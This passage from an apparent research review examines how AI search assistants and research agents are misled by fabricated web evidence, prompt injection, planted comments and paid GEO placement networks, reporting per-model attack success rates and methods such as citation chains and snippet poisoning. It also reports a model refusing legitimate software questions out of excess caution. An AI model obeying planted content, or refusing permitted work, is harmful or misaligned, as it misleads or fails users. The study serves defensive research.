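Aggarwal and colleagues, by contrast, found that quotations, statistics and citations made a page more visible in AI answers. Both results can be true, because a model can quote one page at length and still side with another. Wan and colleagues withheld web addresses and publication dates, so they tested how models of that period weighed wording, not a source's reputation. They also gave the models only one passage on each side, so there was no majority to follow.

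Wan and colleagues also asked the models to rate how convincing each passage was. The ratings bore little relation to which passages the models' answers agreed with.

In *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models* (2025, first released in 2024), Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr tested commercial assistants. They put pages for invented cameras on their laboratory's website and asked Bing Copilot to choose among these and cameras from brands such as Nikon and Fujifilm. Bing recommended an invented camera 34.0% of the time when its page was an ordinary advertisement, and 59.4% of the time when the page also contained text written to manipulate the AI. It recommended the real cameras 57.9% of the time.

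Most of these attacks were prompt injections, so they provide little evidence about misleading content. Nestaas and colleagues also tested descriptions of plugins, add-on tools that an assistant can choose to use. Calling a plugin the best source of news on the internet did not help it, but making extreme claims about its competitors did. The researchers concluded that such claims work without an instruction to the model. However, the example they print both accuses rival providers of money laundering and tells the model to use only the advertised plugin, so it doesn't show whether the accusation would work alone.

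They also tested what happens when rivals copy the attack. With four competing products, a page with the attack generally did better than one without it, so each owner had a reason to use it. But as more pages used it, the assistants recommended all the products less often. Claude 3 Opus, used through Perplexity, often refused to recommend anything when it encountered several attacks. This is the shrinking market in Hu's model. The instructions in these experiments were conspicuous, though, and a model may not refuse when it encounters several convincing false reviews instead. Microsoft added protections to Bing after the researchers reported the problem, so the exact rates are now mainly of historical interest.

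### Invented evidence in search results

The broadest test of false evidence is SearchGEO, the framework that Chen, Ren and colleagues used to compare hidden commands with hidden evidence. It contains 44 questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology. For each, the researchers invented something to promote, such as a diabetes supplement called GlucoBalance Pro. GPT-5.4 mini wrote false pages to match the quality of real search results, and human reviewers removed signs that the pages came from the same source.

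The researchers then intercepted the agent's searches and replaced either the top result or the top three with false pages. Each of 13 models answered every question once with clean results and once under each of six attacks, for 308 cases per model, 264 of them attacks. The researchers counted an attack as successful if the answer recommended the invented product, even with a caveat. No model recommended an invented product when the results were clean.

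These are the success rates for four of the models and the average for all 13, in percent:

| Attack | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4 Flash | Gemini 3 Flash | Average of 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden instruction | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.3 | 0.3 |
| Hidden false evidence | 0 | 0 | 0 | 18.2 | 2.4 |
| False snippet above a neutral page | 0 | 0 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 1.2 |
| One false authority | 0 | 0 | 22.7 | 27.3 | 14.2 |
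| Three sources that agree | 0 | 2.3 | 34.1 | 72.7 | 24.8 |
| Three sources in a citation chain | 0 | 2.3 | 61.4 | 65.9 | 37.2 |
| All attacks | 0 | 0.8 | 20.1 | 31.4 | 13.4 |

In the citation chain, a review cites a false authority and a forum post cites both. A careful reader would count these as one source, but on all ten models outside the Gemini family, the chain worked at least as well as three sources that seemed independent. Chen, Ren and colleagues suggest that most models need to see an authority before they will endorse an unfamiliar name.

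The citation chain succeeded in 65.7% of cases about consumer technology, such as password managers and antivirus software, but in only 18.2% of cases about finance. Consumer technology is the closest of the four subjects to ordinary shopping, so the overall average may understate the risk to shoppers.

The most resistant models avoided manipulation in different ways. Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged the false results as possibly coordinated and based its answers on the other results. GPT-5.4 mini searched only 1.4 times per question on average, which suggests that it relied mostly on what it had learned in training. Searching more did not by itself protect a model. DeepSeek V4 Pro searched 4.9 times per question, and 9.1% of attacks on it still succeeded.

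An attack can also influence an answer without winning a recommendation. In 15.0% of the citation-chain cases that counted as failures, the answer still moved noticeably towards the manipulator's claim. The models were bad at detecting when an attack had damaged their answers. After successful attacks on technology questions, they rated the credibility of their own answers at 0.61 out of 1 on average, while GPT-5.4 mini, acting as an outside judge, rated them at 0.30.

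### How much agreement adds

Chen, Ren and colleagues varied the number of false sources on Gemini 3 Flash, the most vulnerable model. The attack succeeded in 39% of cases with one source, 55% with two distinct sources that agreed and 77% with three. Repeating a single institutional source two or three times made almost no difference. The position of the false pages, whether at the top, middle or bottom of the results, had no significant effect.

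The additional sources brought new text and came from different kinds of site, so the test can't show whether Gemini responded to the number of sources or to the variety of evidence. Boots (2026), in *Networked Synthetic Social Engineering on the Web*, came closer to separating the two by giving a small model, Qwen3-4B, three reports that all relied on one unsupported claim. The model treated the claim as verified in 75.0% of cases when one publisher presented all three reports and in 78.3% when several publishers did, too small a difference to show an effect. The Gemini and Qwen3-4B results would both make sense if models respond more to additional text than to additional names. But Qwen3-4B is much weaker than the models in SearchGEO, and it made so many errors with one publisher that adding more had less room to raise the error rate.

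A single false page can be enough to mislead an agent. In a simulation described in *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (2026), agents accepted a false claim 88.1% of the time when one of ten search results was fabricated, and at least 98.0% of the time when five or more were. In a test described in *The Synthetic Web* (2026), several independent articles support the correct answer, and the false claim typically appears in only one. Agents still made mistakes, which the paper attributes to a failure to search for and compare conflicting evidence, since people given the same task could find the answer.

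SearchGEO's success rates also depend on the assumption that the search engine returns the false pages. Suppose a manipulator publishes three pages and each has an independent 20% chance of reaching the agent. The chance that exactly one arrives is 38.4%, that two arrive 9.6%, and that all three arrive 0.8%. With Gemini's rates, the overall chance of success is:

38.4% × 39% + 9.6% × 55% + 0.8% × 77% = about 21%

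A single page would succeed about 8% of the time (20% × 39%). Most of the improvement from using three pages comes from having three chances to be found. At least one of them is found 48.8% of the time, so three pages would succeed 19% of the time (48.8% × 39%) even if their agreement had no effect. Agreement would matter more if the pages tended to appear together, as they might on a subject that few other sites cover.

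False agreement resembles a link farm because in both cases one party manufactures support that seems to come from many. A link farm may need thousands of pages, which can be nearly identical, whereas three pages that differ from one another can mislead an agent that reads ten results. A search engine can also check the whole web for the pattern of links that a link farm leaves, while the agent sees only the few pages it retrieved. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) simulates what happens when a system counts reports instead of original pieces of evidence. As more reports repeat one piece of evidence, a method that treats them as independent quickly becomes badly miscalibrated. The simulation assumes that the reports share evidence, and it doesn't show how language models behave.

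Copies also make mistakes harder to correct. In another of Boots's experiments, agents had already relied on reports derived from a false source. Agents repaired 36 of 63 reports when a correction also named the reports that depended on that source, compared with 16 of 63 when it didn't.

### Recognizing a fake and still using it

Later tests examined what agents do between reading false evidence and answering. Bi and colleagues gave ten agents the same false claims in three forms: as bare assertions, within natural-looking guides or reviews, and with apparent support such as ratings, certificates and user reports. Each form used 770 false pages among 72,039 real ones.

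The agents were worse at recognizing bad evidence when it appeared better supported. Agents that could search and choose pages themselves were less likely to recommend an invented brand than agents given all the text at once, but they weren't consistently better at recognizing the evidence as false. A prompt urging caution made agents check more often, but those that had already begun to treat the brand as a serious candidate seldom dropped it after checking.

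*Welcome to the Age of Agent Ads* (2026) found a similar gap between recognizing a fabrication and resisting it. The researchers planted invented concepts where models would see them while ranking supplements, beauty products, job postings or rental listings. When asked directly, most models identified the concept as fake in 62 to 95% of trials, and nearly all identified the search snippet written to support it as fake in 98 to 100%. The fabricated information still influenced their rankings.

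A model's ability to spot fakes when asked is therefore poor evidence that it will ignore them while doing something else. One defence suggested by this gap is to have the model judge the important claims in a separate step before it ranks anything. This would probably work better for an invented concept than for a false noise measurement of a real kettle, because the measurement isn't obviously implausible.

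### Warnings and excessive caution

Chen, Ren and colleagues tested two changes to the agent's set-up on three of the more vulnerable models. One was a warning based on guidance from OWASP, a software-security organization. It told the agent to examine its sources, look for two or three independent ones before accepting a claim, and treat web content as potentially hostile. The other was the default set-up of OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, with small adjustments to make the comparison fair. These were the overall success rates of the attacks:

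| Model | No defence | Warning | OpenClaw set-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 31.4% | 24.6% | 34.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 20.1% | 12.9% | 12.9% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 17.4% | 6.1% | 13.6% |

The warning stopped all the attacks that used hidden false evidence on Gemini, where 18.2% had succeeded before. It also made false agreement less successful on all three models, although an agent following the advice to find two or three independent sources may mistake false agreement for such sources. The success rate of false agreement fell from 29.5% to 6.8% on MiniMax, but only from 72.7% to 54.5% on Gemini. The citation chain still succeeded against Gemini in 68.2% of cases, slightly more than without the warning.

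OpenClaw's set-up raised the success rate of the attack using a single false authority from 27.3% to 59.1% on Gemini, but lowered it on the other two models. The researchers did not find out which part of the set-up was responsible. A company that builds an agent therefore has to test the model and the software around it together.

A model that rejects too much can also avoid being misled by fakes. In ten scenarios about installing add-on skills for OpenClaw, the researchers first gave the models unaltered search results. None of Claude Sonnet 4.6's ten answers was useful, and eight denied that OpenClaw, or a way to add skills to it, was legitimate. GPT-5.4 mini gave a reasonable answer every time. When the researchers added three false sources promoting an invented skill, Claude rejected the skill in all ten scenarios, while GPT-5.4 mini recommended it in all ten and supplied the command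 to install it.

The difference held in a comparison across three skill systems, where Claude accepted none of 18 invented skills, GPT-5.4 mini accepted 17 and the larger GPT-5.5 accepted 16. In the main test, however, only 0.8% of the attacks had succeeded against GPT-5.4 mini. If it resisted those because it already had information about the established products, it would have had much less to draw on for new software. A good score on familiar subjects is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe on unfamiliar ones.

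Claude's false rejections seem to have been narrower. They disappeared when the researchers changed some tasks so that the skill only read information, such as flight prices, instead of acting on it. Claude also had none in small tests of another agent system and of ordinary developer tools. Still, an agent that refused every new product would get a perfect score on a test that counts only successful attacks.

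SearchGEO's models have newer versions now, and resistance can change between versions, as Claude's did in the tests of CORE.

### Comments on pages that agents keep reading

A manipulator may not need a new website if agents already read a page that accepts comments. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, by Tingwei Zhang, Harold Triedman and Vitaly Shmatikov, examines agents that run many searches for a single question and write a long report with citations. The researchers gave three open-source systems, STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink, 176 questions on 11 topics, such as cancelling a Comcast contract or finding a good brunch.

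User-generated content (UGC) made up 17 to 23% of the pages that these systems retrieved, and more than half of it came from Reddit. OmniThink retrieved one YouTube video for 11 questions that compared products, and STORM retrieved each of 163 UGC pages for at least two questions on the same topic. Because pages recur like this, a manipulator can try some likely questions, see which editable pages keep appearing and post on one of them, without having to predict a user's question or the agent's searches.

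Zhang and colleagues intercepted the systems' search results and left the web unchanged, to avoid misleading real people. For each topic, they picked the page of user-generated content that each system retrieved most often and added about 13 words to its search snippet. In one example, they added a sentence praising an invented Mexican restaurant near Austin to the snippet for a Reddit post, which led Co-STORM to describe the restaurant as highly recommended.

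The researchers measured exposure, which means that the altered page reached the agent, separately from whether the report cited that page and whether it mentioned the invented name:

| Measure | Co-STORM | STORM | OmniThink |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 60.6% | 76.2% | 57.4% |
| Citation, all reports | 60.6% | 55.2% | 34.4% |
| Mention, all reports | 30.7% | 37.1% | 21.7% |
| Mention, if exposed | 50.6% | 48.6% | 37.8% |

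No report mentioned the invented name without exposure, so the overall mention rate is the product of two others. For STORM:

76.2% × 48.6% = about 37%

According to the paper's abstract, 38 to 51% of reports cited the planted text, but in its results this range is the mention rate after exposure. The mention rates across all reports were 22 to 37%.

Changing the three most common user-generated pages instead of one raised STORM's exposure to 87.5% and its mention rate to 45.8%. The method works less well on topics where few pages recur. In a separate test of 460 questions about medical supplements, exposure was 21.5%, and 46.5% of the exposed reports mentioned an invented compound, or 10% of all reports.

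Adding words directly to a snippet makes the attack easier than it would be in practice, because a search engine chooses which part of a page to show and might leave out a new comment. In a second, more realistic version of the experiment, Zhang and colleagues added about 130 words to the end of full Reddit threads, and the planted text made up no more than 4% of everything the agents retrieved. The systems still mentioned the invented name in 30 to 53% of exposed reports. Even this version assumes that moderators don't remove the comment before an agent reads it.

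The model that wrote the reports, GPT-4o mini, dates from 2024. SearchGEO's results suggest that some newer models could do much better and others just as badly. Zhang and colleagues could not attack commercial systems without publishing false posts on the live web, so they only counted those systems' citations on the same 176 questions. UGC made up 12.1% of the citations in Google's Gemini Deep Research and 0.4% of those in OpenAI's equivalent. Gemini appears more exposed, but either system may have read UGC pages that it didn't cite.

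### The cost of blocking and the failure of filters

Blocking platforms that host user-generated content would prevent this attack on those platforms. When Zhang and colleagues blocked eight of them in Co-STORM, the average number of pages it retrieved per question fell from 12.5 to 10.2. The average quality score of its reports, as judged by a language model, fell only from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5. The researchers argue that blocking makes reports worse and that their measures missed much of the loss, such as first-hand experience that appears nowhere else. This is plausible, especially for questions about how a product holds up after a year of use, but the experiment doesn't show it. Blocking a fixed list of platforms also leaves smaller forums open to the same attack.

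Filtering out odd text failed because a language model had written the planted comments in smooth prose. Such filters often measure perplexity, which is high when a language model predicts a text poorly, and the planted comments had slightly lower perplexity than genuine posts. A filter that removed high-perplexity text would therefore discard honest comments and keep the false ones. Reversing the filter would help a little but would still be unreliable. The best of three such methods scored 0.675 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1.

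An agent could instead ask a language model to inspect every snippet of user-generated content. Zhang and colleagues estimate that this would add 7 to 11% more model calls, and that inspecting every result would add 33 to 61%. They did not test how many false comments such a check would catch.

Checking the finished report for signs of manipulation did not work either. A report with a planted recommendation was more similar to the clean report on the same question than clean reports on different questions within a topic were to one another. One false sentence changes little in a long report, even if the reader acts on that sentence.

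## What has been observed in deployed AI assistants

Most experiments with fabricated evidence add it directly to the AI system's search results. Finding out whether such pages reach assistants without this help requires observing deployed systems. Reporters have published false articles and then questioned commercial assistants about them, and researchers have traced material in assistants' answers to articles written for paying clients.

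### A hot-dog champion, a search agency and a wristband

In early 2026 Thomas Germain, a technology reporter at the BBC, published an article titled "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs" on his personal website. The article, which he wrote in 20 minutes, ranked him first and cited a championship in South Dakota that never took place. According to Newser's *I Fooled AI Into Thinking I'm a Hot Dog Eating Champ* (2026), ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Google's AI Overviews repeated the claim within a day, but Anthropic's Claude did not.

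Germain's case shows that a single page on a little-visited site can put a false claim into an assistant's answer, but it doesn't show how often this happens. Germain had also picked a topic that was easy to dominate. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* notes that Google's search trend for it is a flat line.

Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider then tried to replace Germain as champion by publishing an article about a later contest in Paris, but the assistant kept naming him. In an interview with Scientific American, *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, Germain guessed that more pages supported his claim by then, including his BBC article, which repeated the claim to expose it. If he is right, exposing the false claim made it harder to displace.

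First Page Sage, the optimization firm with about 70 pages praising itself, is a more realistic case because many agencies compete for the same clients. But nobody knows whether ChatGPT would have recommended the firm without those pages. Bailyn, the firm's chief executive, told Kapelke that ranking among Google's first five results and appearing in two or three lists that use words such as "best" is what really secures a top place. ChatGPT might well recommend a firm that already ranks that high on Google even without such pages.

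The most elaborate demonstration aired on Chinese state television on March 15, 2026, in an annual consumer-rights broadcast. An industry insider staged it for the reporters (China Media Project, 2026). Huanqiu's *3·15晚会曝光!有人向AI“投毒”,你搜索的答案可能是广告*, a reprint of the broadcaster's account, describes the steps. The insider bought a GEO program on a shopping site and entered details of a fictitious wristband, the Apollo-9, including "quantum entanglement sensing". The program wrote more than ten articles and posted two of them through accounts he had prepared. Two hours later, he asked an assistant about the Apollo-9 by name. The assistant described the invented features and concluded that the wristband would suit older users.

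Over three days he published 11 articles, made up of eight "expert reviews", two industry rankings and a user review. He then asked for health wristband recommendations without naming the product, and two assistants placed the Apollo-9 near the top. This is the more telling result because the Apollo-9 was competing with real wristbands. The broadcaster didn't say how many assistants he tried, so the success rate is unknown. He also changed both the question and the number of articles, so the demonstration can't show whether he needed all 11.

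aritang, a personal blog and so a weak source, reports that a creator on the video platform Bilibili repeated the trick the next day with another fake product. It also reports that assistants now correctly describe the Apollo-9 as an invention, because news coverage of the broadcast has become the main material on the subject. Publicity seems to have buried one false claim and propped up the other.

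The broadcast also gave some prices, which are hard to find elsewhere. The operator of the GEO program said that websites charge tens of yuan to publish an article and that some publish hundreds of articles a day. At 50 yuan each, placing 11 articles would cost about $80. Another vendor said that assistants change their algorithms every week, so clients must keep publishing to hold their position. That may be true, but he has a financial interest in saying so.

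### Tracing a network from two articles

In *GEOHUNTER*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) traced this trade from the seller to the assistant's answer. They ordered two articles about a fictitious company from a commercial GEO vendor and noted which accounts published them. One account was on Bilibili, which hosts articles as well as videos, and the other was on 360kuai, a news platform owned by the search company Qihoo 360.

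A placement has to name the client, and ordinary writers rarely post about the same obscure brand from several accounts on the same day. The researchers' tool, GEOHunter, uses both facts. It collects everything an account has published, and a language model picks out likely client names. After discarding famous brands and generic terms, the tool searches the platforms for each remaining name and examines every account that used it in a title. It accepts an account that has published since the start of 2025 and meets at least one of three conditions:

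- It posts about two or more clients.
- Its titles closely match another account's titles for the same client.
- It posts about a client within a day of at least two other accounts.

The tool then searches the accepted accounts for more names. The researchers later added Baijiahao, a publishing platform run by Baidu, starting from client names they had found on Bilibili.

The search found 11,680 accounts, of which 3,755 were accepted. Tang and colleagues collected articles from 2,016 of these and excluded 31 real news outlets, which left 1,985 accounts with about 733,000 articles. They classified 466,357 of the articles as placements. The rest were mostly reposted news and company announcements, which make an account look like a trade publication.

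Only the two ordered articles are known to be paid placements. Of the 466,357 articles, 11% name an identified client in the title. The researchers inferred that the rest were paid placements from title formats, a trained classifier and the account's history. A human reader agreed with the labels on 89% of 153 articles, but some agreement would happen by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this, was a moderate 0.52.

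The test of the accounts has a similar weakness. A reader judged that 65 of 72 Bilibili accounts belonged to the network. The tool accepted 60 of those 65, along with five of the seven ordinary accounts, so 92% of the accounts it accepted belonged to the network. Accepting all 72 would have given 90%. The test therefore shows that the tool finds most network accounts, but gives little evidence that it excludes ordinary ones. The researchers also estimate that their search missed about a third of the Bilibili accounts it could have found.

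It is also uncertain whether the accounts belong to a single business. Tang and colleagues describe them as one operation, but say their data show publishing behaviour, not who is responsible for it. Since 2025, 264 of the accounts have published 2,628 placements advertising GEO services, so several agencies may be renting space on the same accounts.

### Ordinary goods and accounts without readers

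Among the network's clients that aren't nationally known brands, 96% of placements promoted legal, everyday goods and services. Consumer goods made up 36%, health products 17%, financial services 14%, and beauty and education 13% each. Earlier studies of Chinese search spam found that it mainly promoted gambling, pornography and other illicit trades, and that at most about a fifth promoted ordinary commerce. This difference is what one would expect if cheap text has made manipulation affordable for sellers of modest products, though the earlier studies counted different things.

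The median Bilibili account in the network had nine followers. One account with a news-style name had only three followers, though it had published 915 placements for 44 clients. An assistant still cited it in an answer about private hospitals. Unlike the fake reviewers on Amazon, who had to convince shoppers, these accounts only need a search program to find them. The median account on Baijiahao, however, had thousands of followers.

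Most of the accounts had no history before their first placement. On Bilibili, 68% began with a placement, and 96% published one within 90 days of their first article. Operators also revived 69 dormant accounts and began posting from 250 old registrations, a cheaper equivalent of buying a lapsed domain for its history. Many accounts soon became inactive, and more than half of those that joined in 2025 published no placement in the last 60 days of the study. Placements on Bilibili still rose 2.8-fold from 2024 to 2025 because new accounts replaced the inactive ones, although that figure may be too high because the count excludes accounts that Bilibili had already removed.

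The timing of the posts reveals the operation more clearly than the articles do. For the median lesser-known client on Bilibili, in 61.5% of the weeks when an account was active on the client's behalf, another account also posted about that client. Shuffling the timing at random reduced this to 29.4%. Timing was also one of the criteria for including accounts in the network, so this result might have been circular, but the pattern remained without the accounts that had qualified by timing alone. One title template, a top ten of anti-wrinkle products, appeared 751 times across 215 accounts. Of the Bilibili placements that reappeared on Baijiahao under the same title, 49% did so within an hour.

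### What the assistants did with the articles

Tang and colleagues then asked nine assistants for recommendations in categories that the network had targeted, such as road bikes and liver pills. They used a first set of nine questions to trace citations. A cited page counted at the strict level if a network account had written it. The extended level added pages whose byline named a network account and pages on other sites whose titles closely copied the network's. The broad level added any page that named the client, including honest coverage.

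Of the 1,580 distinct cited pages that the researchers could open, 4.5% met the strict standard, 7.2% the extended one and 20% the broad one. The true share of paid-for pages is probably between 4.5% and 20%, since the strict count misses copies and the broad count includes real journalism. The questions were modelled on the network's own titles, so these percentages don't apply to everything assistants cite.

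A second set of 14 questions, each about the category of a client with a long-running campaign, measured how often answers named the client. For comparison, the researchers counted how often the same answers named a leading brand that was not in the network. All figures are percentages:

| Assistant | Cited pages, strict | Cited pages, broad | Client named, first set | Client named, second set | Leader named, second set |
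|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wenxin (Baidu) | 18 | 38 | 74 | 46 | 76 |
| Metaso | 5 | 25 | 69 | – | – |
| Gemini | 2 | 18 | 59 | 64 | 79 |
| Google AI Overviews | 2 | 13 | 44 | 59 | 71 |
| 360 AI Search | 1 | 15 | 44 | 74 | 64 |
| ChatGPT | 0 | 16 | 26 | 43 | 62 |
| Yuanbao (Tencent) | 0 | 15 | 26 | 38 | 67 |
| Google AI Mode | 0 | 13 | 26 | 57 | 62 |
| DeepSeek | 0 | 5 | 33 | 36 | 64 |

(The ChatGPT rows come from GPT-4o models released in 2024, reached through a developer interface, so they may not describe what ChatGPT's users now see.)

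In the second set, 52% of 334 answers named the client and 68% named the leader. With only 14 questions, that difference could be due to chance. More importantly, it doesn't measure what the placements achieved, because the study didn't compare the clients with equally obscure brands that bought no placements, or with themselves before their campaigns began. Clients that pay for months may also have been doing well already. Tang and colleagues describe all their results on the assistants as associations, not effects.

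The table contains weak evidence of an effect. The four assistants with a strict share of zero named the client in 26 to 33% of answers to the first set, while the other five named it in 44 to 74%. In the second set, the averages were about 44% for those four and 61% for the others that had enough answers to count. But the assistants that named the client more often also named the leading brands more often, by about nine points, so part of the gap may come from longer lists of brands. An assistant that searches Chinese platforms thoroughly would also find more of the honest coverage of small Chinese companies.

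Clients with more published placements were not named more often. Among the 14 clients the correlation was slightly negative, and a separate check of 40 clients found no correlation. This might mean that placements don't work, that only the first few have an effect, or that clients in difficult categories buy more of them. The category mattered much more. Answers nearly always named the client in five categories, including exam preparation and home storage devices, and seldom did in four others, including cat food and air conditioners. The researchers could not explain the difference.

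Assistants cited only 17 of the 453 accounts that had published for the clients in the first set. Thirteen of these were among the 62 accounts on Baijiahao, and four were among the 391 on Bilibili. Baidu runs both Baijiahao and Wenxin, the assistant that cited the network most, and Wenxin took 27% of its citations in the first set from Baijiahao. The placements therefore benefit from the host's standing, as coupon pages on newspaper sites do, but no editor has agreed to host them.

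AI assistants have repeated a slogan from one bicycle maker's promotional campaign. Since June 2024, 188 accounts had published 1,185 placements for the company, many of them describing a traditional ranking of "one king and four queens" with the company as king. When asked to rank road-bike brands, Wenxin repeated this ranking in two of three runs. Gemini also repeated it, drawing on an article from the network. Google's AI Overviews named a rival as king and attributed the company's title to commercial promotion. Wenxin's answer matched its sources, so checking it against its citations would not have revealed a problem.

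The network was less successful at countering a client's public record. When researchers asked whether a stock-advisory client was reliable, 19 of 25 answers mentioned its regulatory penalty, although the network had published articles defending the client. The network did well at promoting itself, and when researchers asked which GEO vendors were good, 21 of 25 answers named at least one that it promotes.

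### How the titles changed

The network's articles have changed format twice in ways that suggest adaptation. Listicles made up 16% of placements on the main Bilibili accounts in 2024 and 57% in 2025, when Chinese assistants were adding web search. Older accounts hardly changed, and most of the growth came from new accounts that specialized in listicles. Listicle titles often refer to a top ten, include the year and repeat the words a buyer would type.

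The March 2026 broadcast used ranked lists as its example. Titles that announce a ranking fell from 50% of Bilibili placements in December 2025 to 18% in September 2026, while titles phrased as a buyer's question rose from 14% to 22%. Some of the decline may have come before the broadcast, but among 135 accounts that were busy both before and after it, the share of ranking titles fell from 54% to 40%. The drop was uneven across these accounts, and the median account changed little. The number of accounts publishing placements each month did not fall.

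The bicycle maker's campaign kept publishing rankings until the end of August. In September, 71 of its 80 placements took other forms. Many were "corrections" that called rankings or AI answers misleading and then gave the client's "real" standing. The accounts that wrote them were mostly the same as before. The change came while a Chinese regulator was publicly calling GEO marketing a form of data poisoning.

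If this was evasion, it resembles how search spammers kept the same business but changed the signals that gave them away. Tang and colleagues caution that titles alone can't show whether the network was evading detection or its clients wanted to buy something different. Their data also show no sign that assistants had begun to penalize rankings, so the network may have been reacting more to bad publicity than to any filter. Whatever the reason, software trained to spot "top ten" titles in 2025 would have missed much of the network's output a year later, though the shared timing and copied titles would still have been visible.

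### The dispute over the Pravda network

Chatbots also repeat political propaganda, though researchers disagree about the cause. Pravda is a group of Moscow-based websites that republish pro-Kremlin claims. In *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2025), Sadeghi and Blachez of NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, counted 3.6 million Pravda articles from 2024 and argued that the network writes for AI systems, not human readers. When they tested ten chatbots, 33% of answers repeated the network's false claims. The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots* gives a fuller breakdown, with 33.5% of answers repeating a claim, 48.2% debunking it and 18.2% inconclusive.

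Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, got a much lower figure a month later. They asked four chatbots 13 questions, four times from each of two countries, and collected 416 answers. Only 5% supported a false claim. Pravda sites appeared among the sources of 34 answers (8%), and four of those answers used them to support a false claim.

Alyukov and colleagues attribute the citations to "data voids", subjects on which reliable sources have published little or nothing. All 34 citations of Pravda sites came from ten very specific questions, such as one about supposed laboratories in Armenia. Three questions about widely debunked claims produced none in 96 answers. They argue that if Pravda had succeeded in "grooming" the models by flooding the web, its sites should have turned up in answers to all kinds of questions.

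Alyukov and colleagues also criticize NewsGuard for withholding its full list of questions, choosing obscure ones, and counting answers that flagged a claim as false together with answers that repeated it. The last criticism is hard to reconcile with The Decoder's breakdown, which lists debunked answers separately. The obscure questions probably explain more of the difference in results than the counting does, though the two tests also used different chatbots. Alyukov and colleagues used only three broad questions, which is a small basis for a theory, and they call their work preliminary.

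The two explanations are compatible. Lawfare describes disinformation as exploiting data voids, and Riddle Russia argues that the lower figure does not contradict NewsGuard's general finding. Alyukov and colleagues reply that Pravda translates material in bulk, whether or not Western media have covered it, and would concentrate on neglected subjects if it were targeting voids. But a publisher that produces millions of articles doesn't need to target voids, because some of its articles will cover subjects nobody else has written about, as some of Demand Media's did on a smaller scale.

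If the cause is a lack of reliable sources on a topic, blocking Pravda's sites would help against Pravda, but other publishers could still exploit the gap until a reliable source fills it.

Later tests favour the idea that a scarcity of reliable sources matters. For NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), reporters and NewsGuard put 30 questions about 15 false stories from Russia, China and Iran to six chatbots. The chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. They left falsehoods unchallenged less often than ordinary search results did, while the AI summaries on search pages did so more often. Most audits lack such a comparison, so they can't show whether a chatbot is worse than the search engine it replaces. NPR also cites a working paper by Morgan Wack, of the University of Zurich, which found more errors where dubious sources were plentiful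 and reliable ones scarce.

These results don't establish a trend, because each audit used its own set of false claims, and the choice of claims can change the result more than a year of progress in the models. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) found that 11 chatbots repeated false news claims more than 28% of the time in January 2026, but it tested general news claims, not only Pravda's.

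### Companies that rank themselves first

Western companies more often publish listicles on their own sites and rank themselves first. Germain recalled a study in which ChatGPT cited such a list in "something like 44 percent" of searches for the best product or service. He was speaking from memory, so the figure is rough. According to *Google’s AI Search Can Be Tricked by Fake Web Pages* (Ticong, 2026), the BBC found similar tactics around subjects as serious as medical supplements and retirement finance.

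Search engines appear to have begun acting against these pages. PPC Land (2026) reports that Lily Ray, a search consultant, saw dozens of companies' sites become less visible in search on January 20, 2026. Nearly all of them had many listicles, and one had published 2,000 articles that each called the company number one. Ray concluded that Google had probably targeted the tactic. She expects sites that lose visibility in search to lose it in AI answers too, because assistants draw on pages that rank well in ordinary search.

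Ray inferred the cause of the observed losses, and PPC Land cites no confirmation from Google. She started with sites that had fallen and found listicles on them. She estimates that companies are building hundreds of thousands of these pages, so many sites that did not fall must have them too. A company that publishes 2,000 articles praising itself has probably mass-produced other pages as well, and Google might have demoted it for those. The expected loss of AI citations is also uncertain, because ChatGPT cites many pages that don't appear in Google's first results.

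Ray has also seen a warning in Claude's output that the search for the best SEO agency is "highly spammed", and has seen reasoning models skip listicles they classed as untrustworthy. These are single observations of systems whose answers vary between runs. Ray works for an agency that competes with firms like First Page Sage, and her tip prompted Germain's experiment. The press coverage of self-ranking listicles therefore rests on fewer independent sources than the number of articles suggests. A better test of the January losses would compare companies that had many such pages with similar companies that had none, before and after January 20.

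## Detecting and penalizing content aimed at AI systems

If Google did demote companies for ranking themselves first, it applied an established web-spam penalty to a new kind of page. Search engines fought web spam mainly with trained filters and demotion, while regulators made rules about advertising and reviews. Researchers, companies and governments are now trying all of these methods on content written for AI systems.

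### A filter for GEO

A filter for AI-written text would flag the many honest site owners who write with AI, and it would miss generative engine optimization (GEO) that people do by hand. To separate AI writing from GEO, *GEO-Flag* started with 400 web pages last changed before October 2022, when neither ChatGPT nor the term GEO existed. It used language models to make a version of each page with better grammar and to write a new article from a summary, both without GEO. It then applied eight families of GEO methods to the original pages and the AI-written articles.

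Existing detectors did badly at distinguishing GEO texts from unoptimized AI writing. Pangram, a commercial detector of AI text, flagged about 92% of the GEO texts but also 81% of the unoptimized AI-written articles.

GEO-Flag's own detector learns from pairs of texts. It gives every text a score, and training reduces this sum:

error = classification error + max(0, 2 − rise in score after GEO) + size of any change in score after polishing

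Suppose GEO raises a kettle page's score by only 0.5. The second term is then 1.5, which pushes the detector to respond more strongly to GEO. If polishing the grammar changes the score by 0.5, the third term is 0.5, which pushes the detector to ignore polishing.

On 962 test texts, this method raised the detector's F1 score from 0.862 to 0.944. F1 combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of GEO texts caught, and a perfect score is 1. The result is good but less impressive than it looks, because nearly two-thirds of the test texts were GEO and a program that flagged every text would have scored 0.770.

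### What a flag means on the real web

The researchers ran the detector on 10,095 pages that Google Search or Gemini had retrieved for 1,000 real queries. It flagged 898 of them, or 8.9%. Among pages that gave a modification date, the flagged share rose from 7.0% of those modified in 2024 to 12.8% for 2025 and 16.4% for 2026.

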